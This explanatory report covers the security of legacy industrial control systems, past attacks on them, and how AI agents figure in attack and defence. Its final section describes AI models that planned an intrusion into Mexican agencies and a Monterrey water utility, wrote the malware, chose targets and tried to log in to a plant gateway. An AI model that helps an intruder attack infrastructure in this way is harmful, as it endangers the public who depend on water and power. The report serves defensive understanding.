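# AI agents in attacks on, and defence of, legacy industrial control systems

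## What are legacy industrial control systems, and how are they kept separate?

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of controllers, operator screens and networks that run an industrial process, such as treating water, generating electricity or assembling cars. It is one kind of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to the office IT that handles email and payroll. Much of this equipment is old. A legacy system is one still in service whose design predates current security practice and which is hard to patch or replace. Intruders now use AI agents (language models with access to tools, which choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal) to help them break into such systems, and operators install agents in or near the plant to help run or guard it. In both cases, what an agent can do depends heavily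 on how the plant works and how it is separated from other systems.

For a long time, almost nothing connected a plant to the outside. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) how early OT ran in isolation, on specialised hardware and with its own communication protocols (the agreed formats in which machines exchange messages). Then digital controls replaced mechanical ones, manufacturers turned to ordinary operating systems and cheap standard network equipment, and companies wanted to see production figures from head office. Each of those changes made sense on its own. Together they removed much of the isolation on which the old designs depended. (A revision of the guide is under way, with NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) as its first step, but the 2023 text remains the current one.)

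### One pump and one tank

Suppose a pump fills a water tank. A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves or motors. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, the target value entered by an operator, and switches the pump on or off. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a control loop. A large plant is roughly a collection of many such loops, some nested inside others.

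*Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a tutorial and survey, describes how a PLC repeatedly scans its inputs, executes its control logic and updates its outputs, with each cycle taking milliseconds. For the tank, the logic might be "start below two metres, stop above four". Unless an engineer has programmed a check, the PLC does not test whether the reading is true or whether four metres is a sensible place to stop. If the tank is five metres tall and somebody changes the four to a six, the tank will overflow.

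Operators monitor the process on a screen that shows the level, the state of the pump and any alarms, and they can also use it to change the set point. Engineers use a separate computer, the engineering workstation, to write the PLC's program and load it into the device. Both the screen and the workstation provide write access, meaning permission to change settings or programs in the plant as well as read data. Someone with write access can overfill the tank, not only see that it is full.

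SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is software that collects data from many controllers and lets operators send them commands from one place. A water company might use it to monitor and control tanks that are often miles apart. A server in the control centre polls each site for readings at set intervals, which are 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's worked example, over radio, telephone lines, cable or satellite. The server can also send new set points, and a remote site can report an alarm without waiting its turn. Between these exchanges, the local PLC keeps running the pump. If a radio link fails, operators therefore lose sight of the site while the water can keep flowing. Engineers call this loss of view and distinguish it from loss of control. Refineries and power stations, where everything is on one site and tightly coupled, tend to use a related system called a distributed control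 system, though the boundary between the two has blurred.

The readings also go to a historian, a database that records the plant's levels, flows, pump hours and alarms over time. Engineers use it to find out why something went wrong. Managers use it for reports, so it is the one part of the control system that people outside the plant want to read every day.

The safety system is separate equipment that shuts down a process that leaves safe limits. For the tank, it could be a second switch near the rim that cuts power to the pump whatever the PLC is doing. Formal safety systems, which NIST associates with chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants, have their own sensors, logic, and valves or breakers. Their independence matters because a false reading or bad set point in the control system cannot reach a safety system that shares no wires with it. Engineers historically built safety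 systems to stand alone, but some modern designs let them communicate with the control system or even combine the two in a single vendor's product. This gives operators more information, but it also adds a connection that the older design did not have.

### Why old equipment stays, and stays weak

NIST puts the lifetime of ordinary IT components at three to five years and that of OT at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, a study by the security company Bitsight, gives 20 to 30 years for some hardware, and mentions the "if it ain't broke, don't touch it" attitude in industrial engineering as one reason the field changes slowly. The attitude is understandable, because replacing a working pump or PLC costs money and could introduce a fault into a system that has run without one since the 1990s.

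Patching has the same problem. An office laptop can install an update and restart overnight, but a PLC stops controlling its pump while it restarts. NIST notes that operators must plan outages days or weeks ahead, that both the vendor and the plant need to test an update before installation, and that some systems then require revalidation. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with four other departments and agencies, lists the engineering, safety, operations and maintenance reviews that a single change should pass, along with a check that the old cabinet has enough space and electrical power for it. Often there is no patch to install, because the vendor has stopped supporting the underlying operating system. The owner cannot always add third-party security software instead, because the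 device may lack the memory for it and installing it can void the support contract.

CISA warns that an ordinary network scan can knock a legacy device offline, so even looking for weaknesses is risky, and old flaws persist. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) found devices on the internet running software with critical vulnerabilities that researchers had disclosed years before. Rodda and Mavroudis suspect that these vulnerabilities remain because of downtime and the fear of interrupting operations, but they did not ask the owners.

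A missing patch is a fault that someone could fix, but the lack of authentication in many industrial protocols is a design choice. These protocols don't check that a message comes from whoever it appears to come from. The engineers who designed them needed messages to arrive reliably and on time, on a network that only the plant's own machines could reach. Under those conditions, checking the sender would have added delay and a new way to fail, with very little benefit. On a network that outsiders can reach, an intruder can pose as a legitimate device or alter messages in transit, and the PLC will carry out the intruder's correctly formatted commands just as it would those from the control room.

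Secure versions of the common protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but few plants use them. CISA asked operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy and food why, and published the answers in February 2026 as *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate*. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, operators first raised the cost of upgrading a component to communicate securely, which can equal the component's original price. They also doubted that older processors could do the cryptography within the 3 milliseconds that one standard for electrical substations allows certain protection messages from end to end.

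Secure protocols also rely on certificates, which prove a device's identity and expire unless someone renews them. If an operator in a plant forgets to renew one, devices might discard a critical safety message, a more serious failure than the warning page an expired certificate produces on a website. Responsibility for renewal is also unclear, because operators look after the field devices and security teams look after the certificates. Some of the resistance did rest on a misunderstanding. Many of those interviewed assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace. But messages can be signed, which proves who sent them and that nobody has altered them, and still be readable. Clearing that up would help, but it would not address the price or the 3 milliseconds.

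These reasons reflect different priorities from those of office security, which puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first. OT puts human safety first, then keeping the process running correctly, with confidentiality well behind. NIST states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible in a bank, but it could be disastrous in a control room if it keeps an operator from stopping a pump in an emergency. For the same reason, control rooms often have shared accounts and emergency logins, which an office auditor would strongly object to. Confidentiality still matters for some information. A tank's current level is rarely sensitive, but network diagrams, equipment lists and control programs keep their value for years, and an intruder can learn from them how the plant fits together.

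### The Purdue model

If the devices have no defences of their own, the remaining option is to control who can reach them. Operators interviewed by CISA reasoned this way when they compared the cost of secure protocols with the cost of segmenting and monitoring the network, and found the latter more predictable and easier to justify.

This separation is usually drawn using the Purdue model, which arranges a plant's networks in layers, from physical equipment at the bottom to office systems at the top. The table uses the levels from the December 2025 guidance on AI in OT by CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), written with agencies from five other countries. The right-hand column applies the levels to the water company.

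| Level | What sits there | In the water company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Level sensor, pump motor, valve |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC at the tank |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Operator screens, SCADA |
| 3 | Supervision and support for the whole site | Historian, engineering workstation, maintenance scheduling |
| Buffer zone | Servers that both sides may reach | A copy of the historian's data, the entry point for remote access |
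| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Billing, email, management reports |

Lower levels work on shorter timescales. A PLC works in milliseconds, an operator in seconds or minutes, and a manager in weeks. Lower levels should also trust fewer people and machines, because fewer have any reason to contact them. Level 3 connects the real-time equipment to the business systems, and it holds both the plant's history and the means of reprogramming it. Rodda and Mavroudis note that intruders commonly target Level 3 for that reason.

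Segmentation puts the drawing into practice by dividing a network into zones and restricting the traffic between them, typically with firewalls that pass only approved connections. It keeps most outsiders away from devices that would accept their commands, and it limits how far the trouble spreads when someone does get in or a machine malfunctions. CISA adds that each zone should be able to keep working when cut off from the others. A tank that can keep filling correctly while the office network is down is safer against both a break-in and an accidentally cut cable.

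The most important boundary lies between levels 3 and 4. Designers put a buffer zone, or demilitarised zone, there so that no traffic passes directly between office and plant. The historian sends a copy of its data into the buffer, and the manager's report draws on that copy. An engineer working from home has to log in to a hardened machine in the buffer before going further. This puts a password check in front of old PLCs that cannot check passwords themselves.

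A one-way gateway is stricter than a firewall because it physically lets data leave a zone but lets nothing in. A firewall relies on rules, which someone can write badly, and on software, which can have flaws. A one-way gateway's hardware has no return path, so a bad rule cannot create one. The gateway also blocks updates, remote commands and remote access by vendors, which is why the SCADA server has to sit on the plant's side of the device. Staff then carry updates in by hand, often on memory sticks. This shifts some of the risk from the network connection to removable media, which CISA counts as a significant way into isolated plants.

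Rodda and Mavroudis call this approach a "walled garden". They consider it pragmatic, given the cost of securing the devices themselves, but note that the perimeter is a single point of failure with defenceless equipment behind it. Internal boundaries reduce this problem, since an intruder who crosses one still faces the next, but inside the last one the PLC still accepts commands from anyone who can connect to it. An old plant is therefore about as secure as its actual boundaries, which do not always match those on its drawings.

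### Where plants depart from the drawing

This separation erodes partly through carelessness. A technician opens a firewall rule for an afternoon's work and nobody closes it, or someone connects two networks that the plan shows as separate. Staff accounts can also weaken it in a less obvious way. If the same login works in the office and in the plant, an intruder who steals it from an office computer can enter the plant network posing as an employee, even if the firewall works as intended.

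Other openings exist because the plant needs them. Vendors maintain much of this equipment, often remotely, and sometimes no other firm can. CISA calls remote access "a major weakness in OT" but acknowledges that operating widely spread infrastructure may require it. Without remote access, someone would have to drive two hours to reach the tank on the hill. A well-run plant opens the vendor's connection only for an agreed maintenance window and records what happens during it. If the connection is left open permanently, the plant's security also depends on the security of the vendor's own network, about which the plant's operators may know very little.

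Shared data servers open another route. The quick way to give office staff the historian's data is to connect one server to both networks instead of keeping a copy in the buffer, but that server then bridges the two networks. An engineering workstation connected to both is worse because it can reprogram controllers, and Rodda and Mavroudis use such a machine as the pivot in one of their attack scenarios.

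Cloud links do not fit the model well. In the model, data moves up through the levels in order, but some modern controllers can send readings straight from level 1 to a cloud platform. Some equipment now has built-in AI features, and CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that these may need an internet connection. Many security tools for individual computers now also rely on a link to the vendor's servers, so installing them can weaken a plant's isolation.

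Some controllers sit directly on the internet, with no levels above them. Published counts of exposed devices vary widely. Rodda and Mavroudis found 68,243 exposed OT devices in 2025. Censys, a company that scans the whole internet, reports an average of about 134,000 ICS hosts for early 2026 in its *2026 State of the Internet* (2026). Umbelino's figure for 2025 is around 180,000 a month.

Much of the gap comes from differences in method. Each study chooses which protocols to look for, and adding two to the Bitsight list raised its total from about 170,000 to about 180,000. Many of these devices change their internet address often, so a monthly count of addresses can include the same device twice. Researchers also put fake controllers online to study attackers, and scanning services recognise the well-known fakes but probably count the convincing ones as real. Scans also overlook devices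 with unusual settings, which lowers the count. The totals include building heating and lighting controls as well as water pumps and substations, so none of them measures how many waterworks are at risk. The trend is more reliable than the totals, because each company compares like with like over time. Despite years of warnings, Censys reports that exposure has risen about 4 percent since 2024, and Umbelino reports that it has been roughly flat after a peak in January 2025.

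About 70 percent of the industrial control hosts that Censys observes online are on consumer and mobile networks. They are at pump houses, well sites and substations where a cellular modem is the cheapest or only connection available. An operator, vendor or contractor fits the modem, and it may never appear in the plant's network diagrams, records or routine security scans. A researcher who finds the device sees only the name of the telephone company, which doesn't control how the device is configured, so a warning may never reach the utility. Intruders do find such devices. In April 2026, CISA and its partners issued a warning, since updated, about Iranian-affiliated groups targeting internet-connected PLCs in US infrastructure.

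### AI agents and their three roles

A PLC already controls the pump automatically, and plants have used statistical models for years to predict when a bearing will fail. An AI agent differs in that nobody writes out its steps beforehand. CISA and ASD's ACSC define agents broadly, as software that processes data, makes decisions and initiates autonomous actions using AI models. The narrower sense that matters more for old plants is a language model that has tools, such as a database query, a command line or a connection to a controller, and chooses its own next steps towards a goal. The PLC's program gives the same output for the same inputs every time, and an engineer can read it through in advance. Language models usually have some randomness built in, so an agent may act differently when the same situation recurs.

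An agent can meet a control system in three roles. The first is as an intruder's tool, which starts outside the boundary, or just inside it after a break-in, without permission to be there. Most such cases are AI-assisted intrusions, in which people direct the break-in and AI does part of the work; "autonomous" fits only where the AI chooses the steps itself. A plant can face this threat even if it uses no AI. A PLC that cannot distinguish an intruder's commands from an operator's cannot distinguish an agent's from a person's either, so segmentation matters against an agent for the same reasons as before. Agents may change how much skill, time and patience an intruder needs to find gaps in that segmentation.

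In the second role, the agent is an insider component that the operator has installed and given legitimate access to plant data or controls. How much this matters depends on the agent's network level and whether it has write access. According to the same guidance, language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models run at lower levels. An agent that reads a copy of the historian's data in the office and suggests a cheaper pumping schedule can affect the pump only if a person accepts the suggestion. If the agent also has permission to change the set point, it can affect the pump directly at any time. Segmentation then offers little help, because the firewall has an approved rule that lets the agent through.

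The third role is the defender's tool, in which an agent sifts alarms, keeps the equipment inventory or looks for flaws before someone else finds them. This is difficult in old plants because they keep few logs for an agent to read, and an agent that probes the network too aggressively can cause an outage. The role overlaps with the second, because a defender's agent with permission to cut off suspicious connections inside the plant is also an insider component. If it mistakes the control centre for an intruder and cuts it off, the operators can no longer monitor the tank.

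## What do attacks on industrial systems require without AI?

People have attacked industrial control systems without AI for more than 25 years, and published investigations of the major cases show where the effort went. A few attacks took specialists years. Others, including most of those on American waterworks in the summer of 2026, seem to have taken little more than finding a controller on the internet.

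### Two stages

"Kill chain" is a military term for the series of steps an attacker has to complete, any of which a defender can interrupt. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (2015), by Michael Assante and Robert Lee, who taught industrial security at the SANS Institute, divides the steps of an attack on an industrial system into two stages. In the first, intruders study the target, break into its network, secure their access and collect information. This is much like ordinary espionage, and many intrusions stop there. In the second, the intruders use what they have learned to develop an attack for that particular plant, test it (ideally on the same equipment) and carry it out.

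An intruder who can send commands to the water tank's PLC can probably stop the pump by trial and error. But to overfill the tank unnoticed, the intruder has to know which number in the PLC's memory is the upper limit, how tall the tank is, how long it takes to fill and which alarms would alert the operator. Even then, a separate switch near the rim might cut the pump's power. Little of this knowledge would help at another plant, where the same model of PLC might run a conveyor belt. Ransomware, by contrast, works in much the same way on any office computer.

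Assante and Lee therefore expected simple disruption to be far easier than causing a chosen physical effect, and causing that effect repeatedly at will to be harder still. They also noted that an intruder can skip much of the first stage when a controller is connected directly to the internet.

The table sorts the main incidents by what each stage of the attack required. It leaves out the well-known case in Oldsmar, Florida, because it is doubtful that anyone broke in.

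| Incident | Way in | Process knowledge | Preparation | Physical result | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy Shire, 2000 | Radio link to pumping stations | High, from a former job | Little | Sewage spills | Arrest |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Carried into an isolated plant | Very high | Years | About 1,000 centrifuges lost | Iran replaced the machines |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Office network | Moderate | At least six months | Power cut of up to six hours | Crews switched the power back on by hand |
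| Ukraine, 2016 | Office network | High, with errors | Months | Power cut of about an hour | Manual switching and the intruders' errors |
| Triton, 2017 | Office network | Very high, with errors | Possibly three years | Two plant shutdowns | The safety system failed safe |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Stolen office password | None | About a week | Pipeline closed for five days | The intruders did not reach the controls |
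| Lviv, 2024 | Network equipment | Moderate | Possibly nine months | No heating for almost two days | Repair work |
| Poland, 2025 | Exposed network equipment | Low at wind and solar farms | Months at a heating plant | Remote control lost, no outage | Generators ran without the link; security software |
| US water utilities, July 2026 | Exposed controllers | Mostly low | Little for each target | Some pressure loss and flooding | Manual operation and stored water |

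### Where the knowledge came from

Vitek Boden already had the knowledge when he attacked the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia, because he had worked for the contractor that installed the radio-controlled equipment at the pumping stations. The council had then turned him down for a job. According to a case study by Abrams and Weiss (2008), he interfered with the stations on at least 46 occasions between February and April 2000. Pumps stopped, alarms failed to reach the control centre, and about 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, creeks and the grounds of a hotel. Engineers at first looked for faults in the new installation. The interference ended when police stopped Boden's car and found a laptop and radio equipment inside.

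An outsider would have needed to learn the radio system and the layout of the stations, and to obtain compatible equipment. Boden had acquired all of this through his job. The case is old and technically simple, but few later intruders have caused as large a spill.

Stuxnet, at the other extreme, was malicious software that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. The plant had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the software in, knowingly or not. The software then changed the centrifuges' speed while operators saw normal readings. Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2010 that it had probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them, and its total output of enriched uranium kept rising.

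Whoever wrote Stuxnet knew which centrifuges Natanz had, how the plant had grouped them, what speeds would damage them and what the operators expected to see. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. The security company Symantec estimated that the version it analysed had taken five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers, and later found traces of an earlier version from 2005. The *New York Times* reported that Israel had tested the software on centrifuges of the same type. Very few organisations could obtain uranium centrifuges to practise on, and this limited who could carry out the second stage far more than programming did.

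In 2017, the intruders behind Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to install software that would have let them alter or disable the plant's protection. By some accounts, they had been in the company's office network since 2014. The plant shut down in June and again in August, which the intruders almost certainly did not intend. Their software caused a fault, and the safety controllers stopped the process, as designed. The company treated the first shutdown as an equipment failure and found the intruders only after the second.

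The US government later charged an employee of a Russian state research institute. It is uncertain what the intruders planned to do next, but with the safety system disabled, a separate failure or act of sabotage could have led to an explosion or a release of toxic gas. The intruders could reach the safety system because the plant had connected it to other networks, and they could reprogram it because a physical key on the controllers was in the position that allowed this. Turning the key would have taken far less effort than the three years of work a specialist team put into the attack.

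### Power cuts and cold radiators

On 23 December 2015, two months after Assante and Lee published their account, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They disconnected substations at three regional electricity companies within about half an hour. Lee, Assante and Tim Conway investigated the case for SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. They found that the intruders had been in the companies' networks for at least six months, long enough to learn how the operators worked, and had then used the operators' own controls to disconnect the substations.

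The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and power returned within one to six hours. The intruders had also disabled equipment that the control centres used to communicate with the substations, so the companies operated partly by hand for months. The old equipment helped because staff could still operate it on site. A more automated grid with fewer field staff might have taken longer to recover.

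A year later, on 17 December 2016, intruders disconnected a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut roughly a fifth of the city's electricity use for about an hour. This time software sent the commands instead of a person working the controls. The effect was smaller than that of the first attack, but Joe Slowik, an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the intruders had planned something worse. He thought they meant to disable the devices that protect lines and transformers, so that engineers would damage the equipment as they hurried to restore power. That part failed because of mistakes in the software. If Slowik is right, a group that had already blacked out part of Ukraine and had a year to prepare still failed in its first attempt at this second stage. The US government attributes both power cuts to Russian military intelligence.

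In January 2024, an attack on a municipal heating company in Lviv, in western Ukraine, left more than 600 apartment buildings without heating for almost two days in sub-zero temperatures. The attackers made the heating controllers work from false measurements, and the system circulated cold water. Dragos, which analysed the case with Ukrainian data, thought they might have entered the network as early as April 2023. The company had not properly separated its controllers from the rest of the network, and the controllers, like most of their age, accepted any correctly formatted message. The attackers still needed to know what the numbers in those messages represented in a heating system, but that is much easier to learn than how to break a centrifuge.

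On 29 December 2025, intruders attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a manufacturer and a combined heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, published its findings a month later and compared the attacks to arson. At the wind and solar farms, the intruders damaged control and communication equipment. Grid operators could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, where intruders had been collecting information for months, security software blocked a program meant to erase the computers, and the heat supply continued.

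Many of the Polish sites had network equipment that outsiders could reach and lacked basic login protection. Destroying the equipment behind it required some knowledge of the devices but very little knowledge of wind power, and it also cut off the intruders' own access. The attack damaged many devices but did not cause a blackout, which would have been dangerous in that week's severe winter weather.

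### Colonial Pipeline and Oldsmar

An attack can stop an industrial process without reaching its control system. In May 2021 a criminal group used a stolen password for an old remote-access account to get into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The group encrypted office computers and demanded a ransom. Colonial shut down the pipeline to keep the infection from spreading to the control system, and began to restart it five days later. In the meantime, drivers queued for petrol and many filling stations ran dry. Colonial paid about $4.4 million, roughly half of which the Justice Department recovered.

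Investigators found no evidence that the group had reached the pipeline's controls. In Assante and Lee's terms, the attack had no second stage, yet more people noticed it than noticed most attacks that did. Colonial's managers could not be sure that their office and control networks were separate enough to keep pumping. Better segmentation might not have kept the intruders out of the office network, but it might have let the managers leave the pipeline running.

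In February 2021 the local sheriff announced that someone had remotely entered Oldsmar's water treatment plant and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the change on the screen and reversed it at once. The sheriff said the water would have taken more than a day to reach homes and that other checks would have caught the problem. News outlets worldwide reported the story, and federal agencies issued an advisory that treated it as an intrusion.

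In 2023 Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time of the Oldsmar incident, called it a "non-event" and said an employee had probably caused it by mistake. The FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion from outside. This does not rule one out, since small plants keep few records that could settle the matter. But the incident is not evidence that an outsider nearly poisoned a town, though people still often cite it that way. It is better evidence of how hard it can be to tell an attack from a mistake in an old plant with shared accounts.

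### The 2026 attacks on US water utilities

The intrusions in the summer of 2026 are much less doubtful, although counts of them vary. The FBI, CISA and five other US agencies had warned on 7 April, in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), usually cited as AA26-097A, that a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting PLCs since at least March. The victims included local governments, water utilities and energy companies, and a few had suffered operational disruption and financial loss. The agencies thought the group was probably responding to the hostilities between Iran, the United States and Israel.

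They also compared it with a campaign that began in November 2023, in which CyberAv3ngers, a group tied to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, compromised at least 75 devices in the United States. One victim was a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Its machines displayed anti-Israel messages, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026).

On 22 July the seven agencies updated the advisory with findings more serious than on-screen messages. At one US victim, the intruders had replaced a PLC's program with a version that still did its ordinary job but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The agencies also described changes that disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so that equipment could enter an unsafe state without the operators knowing, and they had seen the group copy control programs from plants. A control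 program is one of the best descriptions of a process that an outsider can get, so this looks like second-stage work, done at least partly on controllers that the owners had left on the internet.

Four days later came the wave that made the news. FOX 9's *More than 30 Minnesota water systems targeted in cyberattack* gives the state's own account, of a "coordinated cyberattack" on more than 30 community water systems on 26 and 27 July. On 30 July the FBI and EPA, in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), reported incidents at utilities in at least seven states. (The EPA, the Environmental Protection Agency, oversees the security of drinking water.)

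The press soon reported a higher figure of 12 states. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* relies on unnamed sources for it, and The Record's *Cyberattacks on water systems expand to 12 states* attributes it to an ABC News report. Twelve may well be right, because the FBI's count of seven was a minimum from the first days. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted individual incidents using press reports and CSIS's own analysis. The state figures in Musheno's *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026), as reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026), add up to 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota.

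The largest figure comes from CISA, which said in late August that it had observed malicious activity against "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in the water and wastewater sector during July (quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*). SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) goes further than CISA did by calling the systems utilities. One utility can have exposed controllers at several pumping stations, and "targeted" includes attempts that disrupted nothing. The count also covers all of July, not just the wave at the end of the month. The official record therefore supports more than 100 targeted systems and at least seven affected states, but not 100 disabled utilities. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, so even 100 utilities would be fewer than one in a thousand.

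The intruders locked out operators, who mainly lost the ability to monitor and control their own equipment. The FBI and EPA found that how much this mattered depended on whether the PLC only monitored equipment or also controlled it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. Reported effects included flooding and a loss of water pressure, which is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into pipes. CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation at utilities of all sizes.

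In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, an operator found on the Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump was not working. Workers took the plant offline and drew on a storage tank, and the city asked residents to save water. According to McLaughlin, restoring the flow by running the pump manually took a couple of hours. State health officials had told FOX 9 that they knew of no town asking people to change how they used drinking water, perhaps because they did not count a request to use less or had not heard about Braham.

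A pumping station serving Clayton County, near Atlanta, failed at about one in the morning on 27 July. WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies* reports that some customers had low pressure or no water until about four. The utility told people to boil their water and lifted the advice the next day, after tests. CSIS rated this the most serious of the attacks it mapped, at "medium". Small Wars Journal states as fact that attackers shut the station down, but the utility said only that unauthorised activity "may have caused or contributed to the disruption".

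Elsewhere in Georgia, Coweta County's water authority lost contact with its PLCs and switched to manual operation. An official there told WSB-TV that the attackers seemed to want physical control, perhaps to cause a sewage spill. That is one operator's impression, but it fits another organisation's report to the FBI and EPA that it had found altered control programs at several sites. Some of the July attacks therefore did more than lock operators out.

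For most people, the water kept running. A full tank gives a water system's staff hours to find out what is wrong, while power grid staff have only seconds. Even so, Robert Lee, who now runs Dragos, told McLaughlin that he could not recall "this many targets at once with operational impact". He also knew of victims outside the water sector.

The attackers needed little to get this far. McLaughlin describes devices on the open internet with no further protection, many connected through cellular modems and some still using the manufacturer's default password. LevelBlue (2026), a security company, concluded that attackers can disrupt a plant without specialised malware by using legitimate engineering software and public technical knowledge to exploit poor configuration.

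Similar installations probably also helped the attackers. The FBI and EPA pointed out that when outside firms set up many customers' networks in the same way, an intruder who breaks into one can break into others. This may explain why Minnesota had so many cases, since a contractor with many local customers would produce such a cluster. So would a state government that was good at collecting reports. Small Wars Journal suggests a political motive, given the state's prominence in that year's elections.

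In August, there was still no official attribution for the wave of attacks in late July. The seven agencies had attributed the earlier campaign to an Iranian-affiliated group, but their update came before the July wave. The National Rural Water Association and CISA's *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems* describes attribution as pending and notes only that the timing matched. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* reports that CyberAv3ngers claimed the attacks, but McLaughlin wrote on 12 August that the group had not. Iran is the most likely culprit, but anyone could attack controllers this easy to reach, and LevelBlue points to recent Canadian cases as a sign that hacktivists and opportunists may also target them.

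### Which costs could AI lower?

Attacks like most of those in July already take little effort, so AI agents could not make them much easier. Scanning services already list at least tens of thousands of exposed devices, so attackers have had plenty of targets even if only a small share of those devices belong to American waterworks. An AI agent could work through a list faster than a person and adapt when a device is slightly unusual, so the number of attacks might rise. But the remedy would still be to take the controllers off the internet.

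AI would probably help an intruder most in the second stage, because much of the work is reading, and language models are good at explaining technical documents and code. An intruder with stolen diagrams, manuals and control programs has to work out what they mean, often in an unfamiliar programming language and for an industry they have never worked in. Until now that has taken an engineer, or someone like Boden who knew the plant. AI could also help write software for old industrial protocols, which would have saved the groups behind the attacks in Ukraine and Saudi Arabia some work.

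It is less clear whether AI would have saved the Triton intruders and the Kyiv group from their mistakes. Both seem to have misjudged how real equipment would respond. People normally find such errors by testing on the equipment, which an AI agent doesn't provide. A simulation might do for a simple process such as filling a tank, but simulating a specific old plant requires knowing how its owners have altered it over 30 years, and the drawings may not show that. AI also can't remove a hand-operated valve or a safety system with its own wiring, or drain a tank faster than the pipes allow.

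Other attacks fall in between, such as the altered program described in the July update to AA26-097A. The attacker had to understand one plant's control program well enough to override its safe limits while everything else kept working. This takes skill, though far less than Stuxnet did, and the agencies described it at only one victim. If AI makes this work much easier, intruders who now lock operators out of a hundred controllers could instead tamper with the safe limits on many of them, without a locked screen to alert the operators.

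How likely that is depends partly on why the July attacks did so little harm. Small Wars Journal reports two views among analysts. Iran may have been holding back to send a warning without provoking a larger response, or the attacks may have been close to the best it could do. If Iran was holding back, AI would change little, because a lack of skill was not what limited the attacks, but if it was doing its best, easier access to expertise would matter a great deal.

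## How has AI been used in real intrusions?

Two cases from 2026 provide the most detailed public evidence so far. In the first, an intruder used commercial AI models against the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, and left behind records of what the models did. In the second, five US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI to write software for attacking Siemens controllers, but did not explain how they knew. Nobody has reported physical damage from either.

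### The Monterrey water utility

The utility was one target in a much larger campaign. Between December 2025 and February 2026, someone used commercial AI products to help break into nine Mexican federal, state and municipal bodies. The products were Claude Code, a version of Anthropic's Claude that can write and run software, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At the federal tax authority alone, the intruder reached about 195 million taxpayer records, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT*. Gambit Security, a start-up founded in 2024, uncovered the campaign because the intruder had left logs of conversations with Claude publicly accessible online. Gambit then asked Dragos to help with the water utility because that intrusion seemed to have come close to reaching a plant's systems.

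Dragos analysed more than 350 artefacts (files and other traces), most of them malicious software that the models had written. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude took the intruder's instructions, planned the intrusion, and wrote and revised the software for it. The GPT models processed the stolen data and turned it into structured reports in Spanish. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said there were thousands of these reports and that they specified which internal targets the intruder should attack next, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. Both companies' models therefore helped to choose targets, though Dragos considers Claude the main technical executor.

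The intruder got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and used Claude to gather information about it. As far as Dragos could tell, the intruder had no interest in industrial equipment at that point and had told Claude nothing about it. Claude found a server that passes data between the plant and the office and lets staff monitor and control equipment. It recognised the server as a route towards the plant and rated it a valuable target. It then read the vendor's documentation and tried to log in. Every attempt failed, and Dragos saw no further evidence that the intruder had breached the OT environment.

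The lack of evidence of a successful entry doesn't prove that nobody got in, because Dragos worked largely from the intruder's own material, which might not include something the intruder did by hand from another computer. But a person who had given Claude most of the technical work would probably have used it for this step too, and a successful entry would then have left traces in that material. The intrusion most likely stopped at the login.

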